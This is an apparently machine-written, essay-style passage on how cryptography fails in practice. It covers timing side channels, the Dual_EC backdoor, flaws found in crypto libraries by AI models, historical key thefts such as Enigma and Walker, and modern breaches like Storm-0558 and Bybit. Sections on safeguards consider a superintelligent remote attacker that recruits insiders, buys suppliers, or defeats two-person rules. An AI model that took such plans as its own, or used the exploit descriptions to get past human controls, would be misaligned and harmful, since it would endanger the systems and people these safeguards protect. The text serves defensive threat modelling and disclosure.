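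To decrypt with RSA, a computer raises the encrypted number to a secret power. A simple program goes through the binary digits of that power one by one. At each digit it squares its running result, and if the digit is 1, it also multiplies by the encrypted number. The time this multiplication takes depends on the numbers involved. An attacker who has timed many decryptions can work out which ones would have a slow multiplication at the first unknown digit if that digit were 1. If those decryptions took longer on average than the others, the digit is 1. Otherwise it is 0. The attacker then moves on to the next digit. Finding a 2,048-bit power this way takes about 2,048 choices between two options, instead of a search through 2^2,048 combinations.

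In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh used a related method over a local network to recover a 1,024-bit key from an OpenSSL web server in about two hours. Programmers now try to write constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the key is, but they still miss cases. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.4* lists a timing leak from January 2025 that could have exposed a signing key, and *Vulnerabilities 3.5* lists another from September 2026 that affects less common elliptic curves. The second leak is tiny, so an attacker would have to time very many signatures.

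The official sample code for Kyber, which became ML-KEM, contained a division that took longer for some secret values than for others. Researchers who timed it on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small, cheap computer, recovered secret keys in minutes to a few hours.

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab calculated the private key in a YubiKey 5 by measuring the device's radio emissions. A YubiKey is a small device that people plug in to prove who they are when they log in. Roche had to open it and hold a probe over its chip for a few minutes, using equipment that cost about 10,000 euros. The recordings showed how long the chip took to do one step of a signature, which was enough to work out the key. This timing flaw had been in the chip maker's code for 14 years, and the code had passed about 80 high-level security evaluations. Newer YubiKeys use different code, but owners cannot update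 the old ones.

AI makes the signals easier to read. Mothukuri and Parizi cite experiments in which neural networks recovered an AES key from a single power measurement of a protected device, and others that recovered keys from radio emissions 25 metres away. The radio result came from a laboratory, and ordinary background noise would reduce the range. A superintelligent attacker might need fewer measurements than any human, but it would still need a sensor near the device or a way to measure the device's response times from a distance.

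### A random number generator with a secret entrance

The Debian fault was an accident, but someone could have planted the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator from the NSA that NIST standardised in 2006. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed how such a planted weakness would work.

The real generator uses points on an elliptic curve, but ordinary arithmetic shows the idea. Suppose the standard fixes two numbers, 2 and 27, and the generator keeps only remainders after dividing by 101. If its secret state is 5, it outputs 2^5, which is 32. Its next state is the remainder of 27^5, which is 39. With numbers of realistic size, an outsider who sees the 32 has no known way to find the 39. But 27 is the remainder of 2^7, and anyone who knows the 7 can raise 32 to the seventh power and take the remainder to get 39. From then on, they can predict everything the generator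 produces, including other people's keys. The real generator hides 16 bits of each output, so the holder of the secret number has to try only about 65,000 possibilities.

Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA has the number that relates the standard's two points. However, newspapers reported in 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST withdrew the generator the next year.

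Juniper Networks had used the Dual EC random number generator in firewalls that companies and governments relied on for encrypted connections. Juniper had chosen its own point instead of the standard one, and said that a second generator processed the output. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues then found that someone had replaced Juniper's point in 2012, and that a programming error had kept the second generator from ever running. Whoever chose the new point could decrypt recorded connections. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that hackers working for China had made the change. If so, a design from one country's intelligence agency gave another country a backdoor, and the hackers only had to replace the point to use it.

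### What AI systems have found

In April 2026, three months before the HAWK attack, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found flaws in some of the world's most popular cryptographic libraries. The flaws were all programming mistakes in code for TLS, which protects web traffic; SSH, which protects remote logins; and AES-GCM, a way of using AES that also detects tampering. They could let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues withheld most of the details because the libraries had not been repaired yet, and they conceded that this made their claims hard to check.

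wolfSSL, a library for small devices such as routers, accepted signatures on fingerprints that were too short. Shorter fingerprints make it easier to forge a matching certificate. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview built a working forgery that would let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. wolfSSL's developers rate the flaw critical in their release notes, which Solar Designer (2026) posted to a security mailing list, and credit Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic with reporting it.

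Another wolfSSL flaw disabled the protection against altered messages. If an attacker changes an encrypted ATTACK to DEFEND, the receiver should detect the change by calculating a check value and comparing it with the one that came with the message. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RSSMAMA7 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, one of the library's functions calculated the value, overwrote the one that came with the message, and reported success without comparing them. An outside security firm and wolfSSL's maintainers agreed that the severity was high.

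The Botan library had a function meant to recognise certificates the user already trusted. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* explains that it checked only the name and an identifier, which an attacker can copy, so a fake certificate with the right name passed. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, confirms the error and scores it 9.3 out of 10.

Companies other than Anthropic are also finding such flaws. OpenSSL published twelve in January 2026, and the security company Aisle says its AI system discovered all of them. Schneier (2026) quoted that claim with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. OpenSSL credits Aisle's Stanislav Fort with finding the most serious one, which could crash a program or perhaps let an attacker take it over. Aisle also says it found five of the seven flaws from April, and OpenSSL's credits support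 this, although other people had independently found three of the five. In June, SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* counted 18 more. OpenSSL (2026) credits Thai Duong of the security firm Calif, working with Claude, with finding the worst of those.

Most of these flaws would crash a program or use up its memory, and few would reveal a message. One of the June flaws that could reveal messages involved OCB, a way of encrypting with AES. Each message needs its own starting value, but one OpenSSL function ignored the value it received and used the same one every time. Equal blocks in the same position in different messages then produced equal ciphertext, and someone who captured one message could forge others, even though AES itself worked correctly. The flaw affected only programs that used this function, which OpenSSL had advised against, and web traffic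 does not use OCB.

Anthropic's totals are harder to judge because they cover all types of software and few details are public. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws in May, of which Anthropic knew of 97 repairs. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 repairs. The repaired share doubled to 12%, while the number without a known repair tripled to about 4,500. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it. The security company VulnCheck later found 18 published cases that maintainers had already repaired before Anthropic told them. This makes the totals a less reliable measure of new discoveries, though the flaws were real. Carlini and colleagues had asked outside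 experts to assess 198 of the model's reports, and the experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

### Proofs that code is correct

The main response to these faults is to prove that the code is correct. A specification defines what a function should compute, usually in short, readable mathematics. The fast version that runs on real machines is much longer and more complicated. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that the fast version gives the specified result for every possible input, whereas testing can cover only some inputs.

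HACL\*, a library from researchers at Microsoft, Inria and Carnegie Mellon University, comes with proofs that its code gives the specified result, never reads or writes outside its own memory, and never uses a secret to decide which instruction to run next or which memory address to read. The second property rules out errors like Heartbleed, and the third removes the most common timing leaks. Firefox and the Linux kernel use parts of HACL\*, and Python adopted about 15,000 lines of it in 2025 for its standard hash functions.

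Amazon's library AWS-LC has proofs for selected functions, including some for AES-GCM and elliptic curves. The proofs apply to particular processors, and some cover only certain input lengths. The guarantee differs from one function to the next, even within the same cipher. For ML-KEM, automated tools check that the C code stays within its memory, and separate proofs show that some of the hand-written machine code computes the right result.

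The seL4 project verified a kernel, the part of an operating system that keeps programs apart. The 2009 proof covered 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years. Researchers later proved that the kernel does not let one program read another's data without permission, which would stop a malicious program from reading a stored key. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines, about 4,600 times as many, although much of that is code for devices that any one computer doesn't have.

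Every such proof depends on assumptions. seL4's proofs do not cover timing, and they assume that the processor works as described. That assumption failed on many Intel processors, where the Meltdown flaw, published in 2018, let programs read memory that the hardware should have kept from them. HACL\*'s guarantee about timing does not cover the power a chip uses or the radio waves it emits, so it would not stop a probe like Roche's.

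The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Wi-Fi's WPA2 protocol had a mathematical proof of security, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef found that an attacker could make devices install the same key again and reuse values meant for a single message. The proof did not cover when a device should install the key. Dual_EC_DRBG is a worse case, because code that followed the standard exactly would have passed a correctness proof even though it contained the backdoor. In the Debian case, a proof covering the function that fills the pool would have failed as soon as the maintainer removed the line, but no proof about code can show that the data going into the pool is unpredictable.

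### Who gains more from AI

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the end. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for making software safer. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers could have the advantage during the transition. They work for a company that sells language models to defenders, but their argument is sound for code that somebody maintains, because a defender can search the code for faults before releasing it and one repair protects everyone who installs it.

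The OpenSSL library may be running out of serious errors that current AI systems can find. When people search separately and find mostly the same errors, there are probably few left that any of them could find. Four people or teams reported one of the June flaws to OpenSSL within eleven weeks. That flaw could have let an attacker use a recipient's responses in place of the recipient's key. VulnCheck describes another OpenSSL flaw that Aisle found and repaired well before Anthropic reported it. All eight flaws that OpenSSL published for version 3.5 on 10 and 17 November were of low severity.

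However, the searchers probably use similar tools, so they would tend to notice and miss the same errors. A much better reader of code may find errors that all of them overlooked. Mythos Preview found a way to crash OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, through an error that people had missed for 27 years. The search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. As with attacks on ciphers, the number of flaws people have found is a poor guide to the number that exist. But defenders can prove that whole classes of attack on code are impossible, which nobody can yet do for AES.

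AI could make those proofs much faster to write. OpenAI says it had its 3-SAT result checked in Lean a day after its model found the argument, and proofs about code need the same kind of painstaking, checkable work. If a model could do 20 person-years of it in a week, verifying a whole cryptographic library would be practical. Verifying everything else on a phone would be much harder, because someone would first have to write down what millions of lines of code are supposed to do.

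A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, which gives them a lasting advantage over devices that never receive it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a report of a Linux flaw that developers had already repaired. In half a day, for under $1,000, the model wrote a program that used the flaw to take full control of a machine. Owners who update within hours may be safe, but many cannot update that quickly. The worst OpenSSL flaw from June also affects versions 1.1.1 and 1.0.2, and OpenSSL provides repairs for those versions only to customers who pay for premium support. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warns that older devices may never get the wolfSSL repair and advises owners to keep them off the internet.

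Defenders therefore have better prospects in browsers, large websites and new phones, which have paid maintainers and frequent updates. Attackers have better prospects in old routers, industrial controllers and plug-in security keys whose software nobody can change. Many connections link a well-maintained system to one that is not, and the attacker can choose which to attack. Repairing a flaw also does not protect traffic that someone recorded while the flaw was active.

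## Stolen keys and betrayed codes in military systems

Armed forces have lost keys in many ways besides software faults, and historians can now describe some of those losses in detail because the secrets are old. In the four cases below, an enemy or supposed friend read secret messages for years, mostly because of how people made, used or guarded keys and machines.

### Enigma

In the Second World War, German forces encrypted their radio messages with Enigma, a machine with rotors that turned as the operator typed and a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters. With ten plugboard cables and three rotors chosen from five, it had about 1.6 × 10^20 settings, equivalent to a 67-bit key and too many for anyone in the 1940s to search.

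The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had already found a way to avoid most of the search. As *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* explains, operators chose three starting letters for each message and encrypted them twice, to make sure the receiver got them right. The first and fourth letters of every message were therefore encryptions of the same letter. With enough messages from one day, Rejewski could chart which first letters went with which fourth letters. If A led to R, R to D, and D back to A, those letters formed a loop of three. Changing the plugboard changed the letters in the loops but not the loops' lengths, which depended only on the rotors. The three rotors then in use had only 105,456 possible settings, and the Poles catalogued them.

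The Germans dropped the double encryption in May 1940, but operators had other bad habits. John Herivel, a codebreaker at Bletchley Park in Britain, had predicted in February that some of them would take shortcuts when choosing the day's first starting position. The idea produced nothing for three months. Then, according to *the Herival tip* (ianG, 2016), some operators began leaving the rotors close to where they had been during setup, which gave away part of the day's key.

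On another network, someone made the day's code for writing digits by numbering the letters in the first five plugboard pairs. *The History of Hut 6*, an internal Bletchley account, calls this an "incredible piece of enemy carelessness". Anyone who solved the digit code learned those five pairs. If the plugboard had ten pairs, that reduced the possible plugboard settings from 150 trillion to 7.6 million.

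The codebreakers could also guess some of the words in predictable messages, such as a weather report that a station sent at the same hour every day. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so they could slide the guessed phrase along the message and reject any position where a letter matched. For a 20-letter phrase, this ruled out more than half of the wrong positions. A machine called the bombe then ran through the rotor settings and rejected those that would have required one letter to be plugged to two others.

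The British stole keys when guessing failed. In 1941 the navy boarded two German weather ships and took the key sheets for June and July. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats added a fourth rotor to their cipher machines, and Bletchley could hardly read their messages for ten months, until sailors recovered a new codebook from a sinking submarine.

The Germans suspected several times that something was wrong, but mostly blamed spies. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997), an essay by a US Navy captain, suggests several reasons. Other explanations, such as radar and air reconnaissance, were usually available, and the British took care to provide them. Replacing the cipher machine everywhere would have been very hard in wartime. The service responsible for the ciphers also investigated them. The British did conclude that the Germans were reading the British naval code, and replaced it.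 Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, still did not know about Bletchley when the war ended, and Britain released the details only in 1974.

### Venona

Soviet spies and diplomats used one-time pads, which are unbreakable only if nobody reuses a page. A clerk replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then added random digits from the pad. But the Soviet factory that made the pads produced some pages twice. *Venona* (Hatch, 2022) gives the probable reason as wartime pressure as German armies approached Moscow. The factory distributed the duplicates so that no user could notice.

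Say one clerk sends the code number 3742 and another sends 8105, and both add the pad digits 5968 without carrying. The messages go out as 8600 and 3063. An eavesdropper who subtracts the second from the first, without borrowing, gets 5647. Subtracting 8105 from 3742 the same way also gives 5647, because the pad digits cancel out.

The eavesdropper can then guess that 3742, the code number for a common word, appears in the first message. If it does, the second message must contain 3742 minus 5647, which is 8105. If 8105 is also a common code number, the guess is probably right, because a wrong guess usually gives a number that rarely appears.

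American codebreakers had to search thousands of telegrams for pairs encrypted with the same page, and then work out what the code numbers meant. They began in February 1943, but Meredith Gardner did not read parts of any KGB message until the summer of 1946. According to the National Security Agency's *Venona Story*, they could eventually read at least part of 49% of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 1.8% of those from 1942, when there were few duplicate pages. Passages encrypted with pages used only once remain unreadable.

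The messages exposed Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on atomic bomb secrets, and many other agents. Moscow found out about the project through its own spies, including Bill Weisband, who worked in the American codebreakers' Russian section from 1945 to 1950. But as the National Security Agency points out, the Soviets could not get the messages back. Analysts kept working on them until 1980. William Crowell, who later gave Congress the estimate for a 128-bit search, had decided in 1977 to wind the project down.

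### The Walker ring

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in October 1967. He started with a photocopied document that he carried out in his pocket, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). He later sold key lists for the Navy's cipher machines. After he retired in 1976, his friend Jerry Whitworth, who was still in the Navy, kept supplying him. Walker's son and brother also joined the ring.

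The ciphers themselves were probably sound. In January 1968, North Korea captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, with a widely used cipher machine, the KW-7, on board. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the armed services were not too worried, because they assumed that the Soviets could not read messages without the key lists. It was sensible to design a machine whose security depended on the keys, but Walker was selling the lists. Audits could show that every list was still in the safe, but not whether someone had copied one. Schneier, in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, quotes an officer's thesis on why the system was so defenceless against "one rogue sailor, acting alone".

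Smith estimates that the Soviets could read the messages from 1967 to 1984. A KGB defector said that Walker's material had let them decipher more than a million of them. Many were probably months old and of little use in battle by the time the Soviets read them, but the Soviet navy learned from them how far behind it was and which American weapons were coming next.

Soviet ships kept turning up in the right place to watch American exercises, and Rich Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, privately wondered about the codes. Investigators usually blamed careless talk. Smith adds that changing the cipher system would not have helped, because Walker and Whitworth would have passed on the new one.

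The FBI learned of Walker's spying because his former wife, Barbara, telephoned in November 1984. By then the KGB had paid him about a million dollars, according to FBI Studies (2015). A few weeks after his arrest in May 1985, officials called the damage "serious but not catastrophic". The Navy promised to cut the number of people with access to secrets and to begin random briefcase checks, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*, but such checks would not have found the photocopy in Walker's pocket.

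### Crypto AG

In the cases so far, the owners of the machines at least wanted them to be secure. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) tells the story from an internal CIA history leaked to the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF.

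The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had agreed in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1967 the company released its first fully electronic model, which the NSA had designed. The NSA analyst Peter Jenks had noticed that such a machine could seem to produce an endless stream of random characters while repeating itself after a fairly short interval. Repetition has the same effect as using a page of a one-time pad twice, and it let the NSA decrypt in seconds some messages that might otherwise have taken months. The company also sold secure versions to friendly governments.

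By the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. American spies could read 80 to 90% of Iran's encrypted messages. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the company's links to the West.

Some of the company's own engineers nearly found out. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. An engineer, Peter Frutiger, had apparently repaired the machines in Damascus without permission, and the company fired him. Two others, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, found they could break one model by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text. Caflisch later designed a strong algorithm, which went into 50 machines before managers noticed. The managers sold those machines to banks and put the weak version in the rest.

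The agencies then recruited a respected mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, to design weaknesses that were harder to see. Each weakness had to escape ordinary statistical tests and look like a mistake if someone found it. When Argentina suspected its machines after the Falklands War in 1982, Widman told its officials that their main model was "unbreakable", and they kept buying.

The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, confirms that the company exported weak machines. It also accepts the CIA history as authentic, though the committee found errors in the details about Switzerland. The committee believes that Swiss authorities never received weak machines, partly because they could inspect and influence the designs. Other customers could have avoided most of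 the risk by using a published cipher that outsiders had tried to break, in equipment they could examine.

### How the losses came to light

| Case | What was sound | What failed | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma | Too many settings to search | Operators' habits, predictable phrases, captured keys | 1933–1945, with gaps | British disclosure in 1974 |
| Venona | Pad pages used once | Pages made twice | Analysis from 1943 to 1980 | Soviet spies in the 1940s, public release in 1995 |
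| Walker | Probably the ciphers | A trusted man with a photocopier | 1967–1984 | A call from his former wife |
| Crypto AG | The versions for friendly governments | The maker | 1970–2018 | A leaked CIA history in 2020 |

These cases show how a sound cipher can fail in use and that its owners can miss the loss for a decade or more, but not how often this happens. An agency that still reads an enemy's messages has good reason to keep quiet, so the public learns mainly of operations that ended, leaked or became harmless to admit. If Barbara Walker had not telephoned the FBI, historians might still describe the Navy's codes of the 1970s as secure. The cases also exclude networks that nobody penetrated.

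It is also unclear whether each of these losses decided a conflict. A North Vietnamese prison camp at Son Tay was empty when American troops raided it, and Smith asks whether the Soviets had read the plans and warned their ally. He also says that North Vietnam may have learned of the raid from its own sources, or that the Soviets may have been unwilling to risk exposing Walker for such a small gain.

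### How modern forces guard keys

American forces have replaced most paper key lists with electronic keys. In outline, a secure facility generates and encrypts a key, then sends it to a handheld loading device, which a soldier plugs into a radio. The radio decrypts the key inside protected hardware, so the soldier never sees it and can't photocopy it. The hardware is also built to erase its keys if someone tries to open it.

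Each key is valid for a limited time, often a day, a week or a month. If an enemy captures a radio, the other radios can switch to a new key. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a single theft, but not from a thief who can steal the new keys each month, as Walker and Whitworth could.

American rules require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles the most secret keys, and the keys must be kept in a safe that neither person can open alone. Someone who wants to copy a key therefore has to recruit or deceive a colleague. The United States tightened these rules after the Walker case.

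Classified messages also travel on networks with no ordinary connection to the internet. This isolation is useful but imperfect, because people carry files across the gap. In 2008 a malicious program called agent.btz got into classified American military networks after someone put an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. A program that gets in this way still needs a route to send stolen data out, which is often harder than getting in.

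### Nuclear locks and launch orders

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. He wanted to prevent a host country or a rogue officer from using the weapons without his approval. The weapon will not arm until someone enters the right code.

Some codes in published descriptions are only four or six digits long. A six-digit code has a million values, about 20 bits, and a computer could try them all in an instant, but later locks disable the weapon after a few failed attempts. Ten attempts give a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. Designers also bury the lock deep inside the weapon, so trying to bypass it is likely to break something the weapon needs. The protection therefore comes mostly from the hardware, and an attacker cannot copy the weapon and make unlimited guesses, as it could with an encrypted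 file.

A lock's security also depends on the code people set. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because commanders feared that a real code might delay a launch. The Air Force has disputed this. Britain relied on its officers' discipline instead. Until 1998, the lock protecting the arming switch on some of its bombs opened with a simple cylindrical key, like those for bicycle locks.

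An American president proves his identity to the Pentagon with a code printed on a card that he or an aide carries. The Pentagon then sends an encrypted order, and the launch crew compares a code in the order with one from a sealed packet in their safe. Two officers must agree that the codes match before they turn their keys together. According to public accounts, all of this depends on secrets that both ends received in advance, so breaking all public-key encryption would not be enough to let an attacker forge a launch order.

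The codes show who gave an order, but not whether that person had good reasons. In November 1979 someone loaded a training exercise into the American warning system, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found no sign of one. If an attacker could falsify several sources of warning at once and persuade a president that missiles were coming, the president would issue a genuine order with genuine codes.

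### What an enemy can do without the key

Even if every key stays secret, an eavesdropper can record who sends messages to whom, when, how often and from where. This is called traffic analysis. In 1933 Joseph Wenger, an American naval officer, used it on radio messages from the Japanese navy's manoeuvres. In about six months he had worked out how the fleet was organised, and he wrote a 115-page report (Station HYPO, 2025). He also learned that the Japanese knew their messages were being intercepted and had taken new precautions. A computer could now do much of this work in moments.

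Forces can hide the pattern of their message traffic by adding meaningless messages to keep the rate constant, so that a busy day looks like a quiet one. But the extra messages use up capacity, and each transmission may reveal where the transmitter is.

Jamming drowns a signal in noise. A radio can resist by hopping rapidly among, say, 1,000 channels in an order that depends on a secret key. A jammer that doesn't know the order has to spread its power over all of them, which leaves a thousandth for each. A strong enough jammer close to the receiver can still drown out the signal. Excalibur artillery shells steer by encrypted military GPS signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the shells' success rate in Ukraine had fallen from 70% to 6% within six weeks as Russian forces adapted their jamming. Both sides now control some drones through a long optical fibre,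 which radio jammers cannot affect.

Some military communications are not encrypted at all. In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had intercepted live video from American Predator drones with SkyGrabber, a $26 program intended for downloading other people's satellite internet traffic. American troops had found recordings of the video on a captured militant's laptop the year before. The militants could not control the drones. The Pentagon had known about the unencrypted link since the 1990s but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. Encrypting the video would have required upgrading much of the network and giving a key to everyone who needed to watch.

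People can also choose the wrong channel. In March 2025 Mike Waltz, then President Trump's national security adviser, set up a Signal group to discuss the attack on the Houthis and mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*. According to the *Guardian*, a White House review found that Waltz's phone had saved Goldberg's number under an official's name. About two hours before the first strikes, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the group when aircraft would take off and bombs would fall. The officials had classified networks on which Goldberg could not have had an account. People outside the group learned of the mistake only because Goldberg published it.

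### Safeguards against a remote attacker

An attacker that can act only through networks and persuasion could not have boarded the German weather ships itself. It would have had to get someone else to do it through persuasion, payment or deception. The strongest safeguards against such an attacker are therefore the ones that require someone to be in a particular place with a particular object. A printed code in a sealed packet is not on any network, and a crew that follows its instructions will not accept an order without the code, however convincingly the attacker imitates a general's voice. Greater intelligence also does not help against a lock that allows only a few guesses, unless the attacker can learn the code or find a fault in the lock.

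Hardware that never reveals its keys also helps, because even a traitor cannot extract them. But an attacker that controls a computer authorized to use the device can decrypt messages with it without obtaining the key. Electronic key distribution eliminates the paper keys that Walker copied, but a fault in the central system could expose far more keys than he handled.

The two-person rule would make recruitment much harder. Suppose 1 in 100 people with access would sell a key. Among 1,000 people who can each reach a key alone, there would be about ten sellers. If the 1,000 people work in 500 fixed pairs instead, the chance that any pair contains two sellers is about 5%. This assumes random pairs, but a seller can recruit people he knows, as Walker did with his friend and his relatives. An attacker that can study everyone's messages and debts might arrange for two sellers to be paired. It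 could also deceive both people with one false order, unless orders must carry a code that the attacker lacks.

Background checks and security training would probably help least. Walker passed as a loyal sailor for years without expert help, and a superintelligent attacker could coach a recruit through every interview. Buying equipment from a trusted company is no better unless the buyer can inspect it. The CIA and West German intelligence bought Crypto AG for $5.75 million through a Liechtenstein law firm, and a remote attacker with money could buy a company the same way. It could also design weaknesses that an engineer like Caflisch would not find.

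An attacker can do traffic analysis without persuading anyone if it has access to the equipment that carries the messages or to receivers within range. Jamming needs a transmitter, which the attacker would have to hijack or have someone build.

Smith recommended a permanent interagency committee to investigate any sign that an enemy knew too much, so that the people responsible for a cipher would no longer be the only ones investigating. He also suggested sending the most sensitive messages by officer courier. Couriers are slow and can be bribed, but an attacker on a network cannot intercept a sealed envelope without help from someone who can reach it.

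## Stolen keys in civilian systems

John Walker sold the encryption keys of one navy, but a technology company may hold a single key that protects the mail or money of millions of people. An attacker who can use that key doesn't need to break a cipher.

### A key to government mailboxes

When someone logs in to webmail, the service gives their browser a token, a short piece of data that names the user and carries a digital signature. The browser sends the token with every request, so the user doesn't have to keep typing a password. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox named in the token. Anyone who has the signing key can therefore make a token for any user without knowing that user's password.

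In May and June 2023 a group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into email accounts with a stolen key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel of officials and outside experts, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counts 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

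The key should have been useless by then, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But that year Microsoft stopped replacing such keys after linking the manual replacement process to a major outage, and it had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active.

The key was also meant only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it opened government mail too. In 2018 the company began publishing its consumer and business keys in one place. Its shared code checked that a token's signature was valid, but not that the key was the right kind for the account. When developers connected the business mail system in 2022, they wrongly assumed the code checked both, so the stolen key opened essentially any mailbox on the service.

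The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alarm, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, for unusual access to mailboxes. The alarm used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including one that the group had a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography. In September 2023, Microsoft said that a signing computer had crashed in April 2021 and that a snapshot of its memory had included the key. It said the snapshot had then been moved to a less protected network, where the group could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a snapshot containing the key, but it did not correct the public account until March 2024. It still thinks a mistake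 of this kind is the most likely explanation. It no longer had the logs that might have settled the question, and the Cyber Safety Review Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

A forged token looks the same whether the forger stole the key or calculated it, so it was reasonable to check the quantum hypothesis. After Microsoft cancelled the key, the group tried and failed to make new tokens, then went back to phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords). This makes the quantum hypothesis very unlikely, because attackers who could calculate private keys from public ones would have calculated the next key.

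### False certificates for Google

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, one of the companies that sign websites' certificates. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the investigation, describes how an intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011. The servers that signed certificates had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder reached them on 1 July by passing traffic through other computers on the company's network. The intruder created the first false certificate on 10 July. Investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not be sure they had found them all.

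One of the false certificates was for Google. It had a valid signature from a trusted company, but the attacker held the matching private key. Someone then redirected internet users in Iran, probably by planting false entries in the directories that turn a site's name into a network address. Their browsers set up properly encrypted connections to the wrong computer, which could decrypt everything they sent, including passwords. Browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses received the false certificate, 95% of them in Iran. This only roughly indicates how many people were affected, because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

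DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one for Google. That certificate was discovered on 28 August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's browser, Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were on the same servers as the signing software, so investigators could not tell which of the company's certificates were genuine. Browser makers stopped trusting any of them, and DigiNotar went bankrupt. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not reporting the attack to customers and governments immediately.

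Browser makers later created a defence called Certificate Transparency. Authorities now enter new certificates in public logs, and the main browsers reject certificates that are missing from them. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. This makes it much harder to use a false certificate secretly for weeks, but an attacker may still have hours before the owner notices and browsers stop accepting it.

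### Three signatures on the wrong transaction

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large part of its customers' money in a wallet that needed signatures from at least three people. The signers kept their keys on hardware devices and managed the wallet through a web page run by another company, Safe.

The attackers began with a Safe developer's laptop. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's statement that they got past the second login check by hijacking tokens from the developer's cloud sessions. According to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*, Safe required that check every 12 hours, so the attackers had to fit their work around the developer's working day. On 17 February 2025 they altered Safe's web page.

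Four days later, Bybit's staff started what looked like a routine transfer. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) shows that the altered page behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. It showed them the transfer they expected but sent their devices a different transaction, which gave the thieves' program control of the wallet. After each signature, the page restored the original details, so the next signer apparently saw a routine transfer too. With three signatures, the thieves could empty the wallet. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

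The signers' devices may well have displayed the real transaction, but in long strings of characters that few people could interpret. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an investigator who said the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on the device. Even a careful signer might have approved it, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of a similar type in January. Bybit (2025) stressed that outside experts had found no break-in to its own systems. That appears to be true, which means the thieves didn't need to break into Bybit's systems to take the money.

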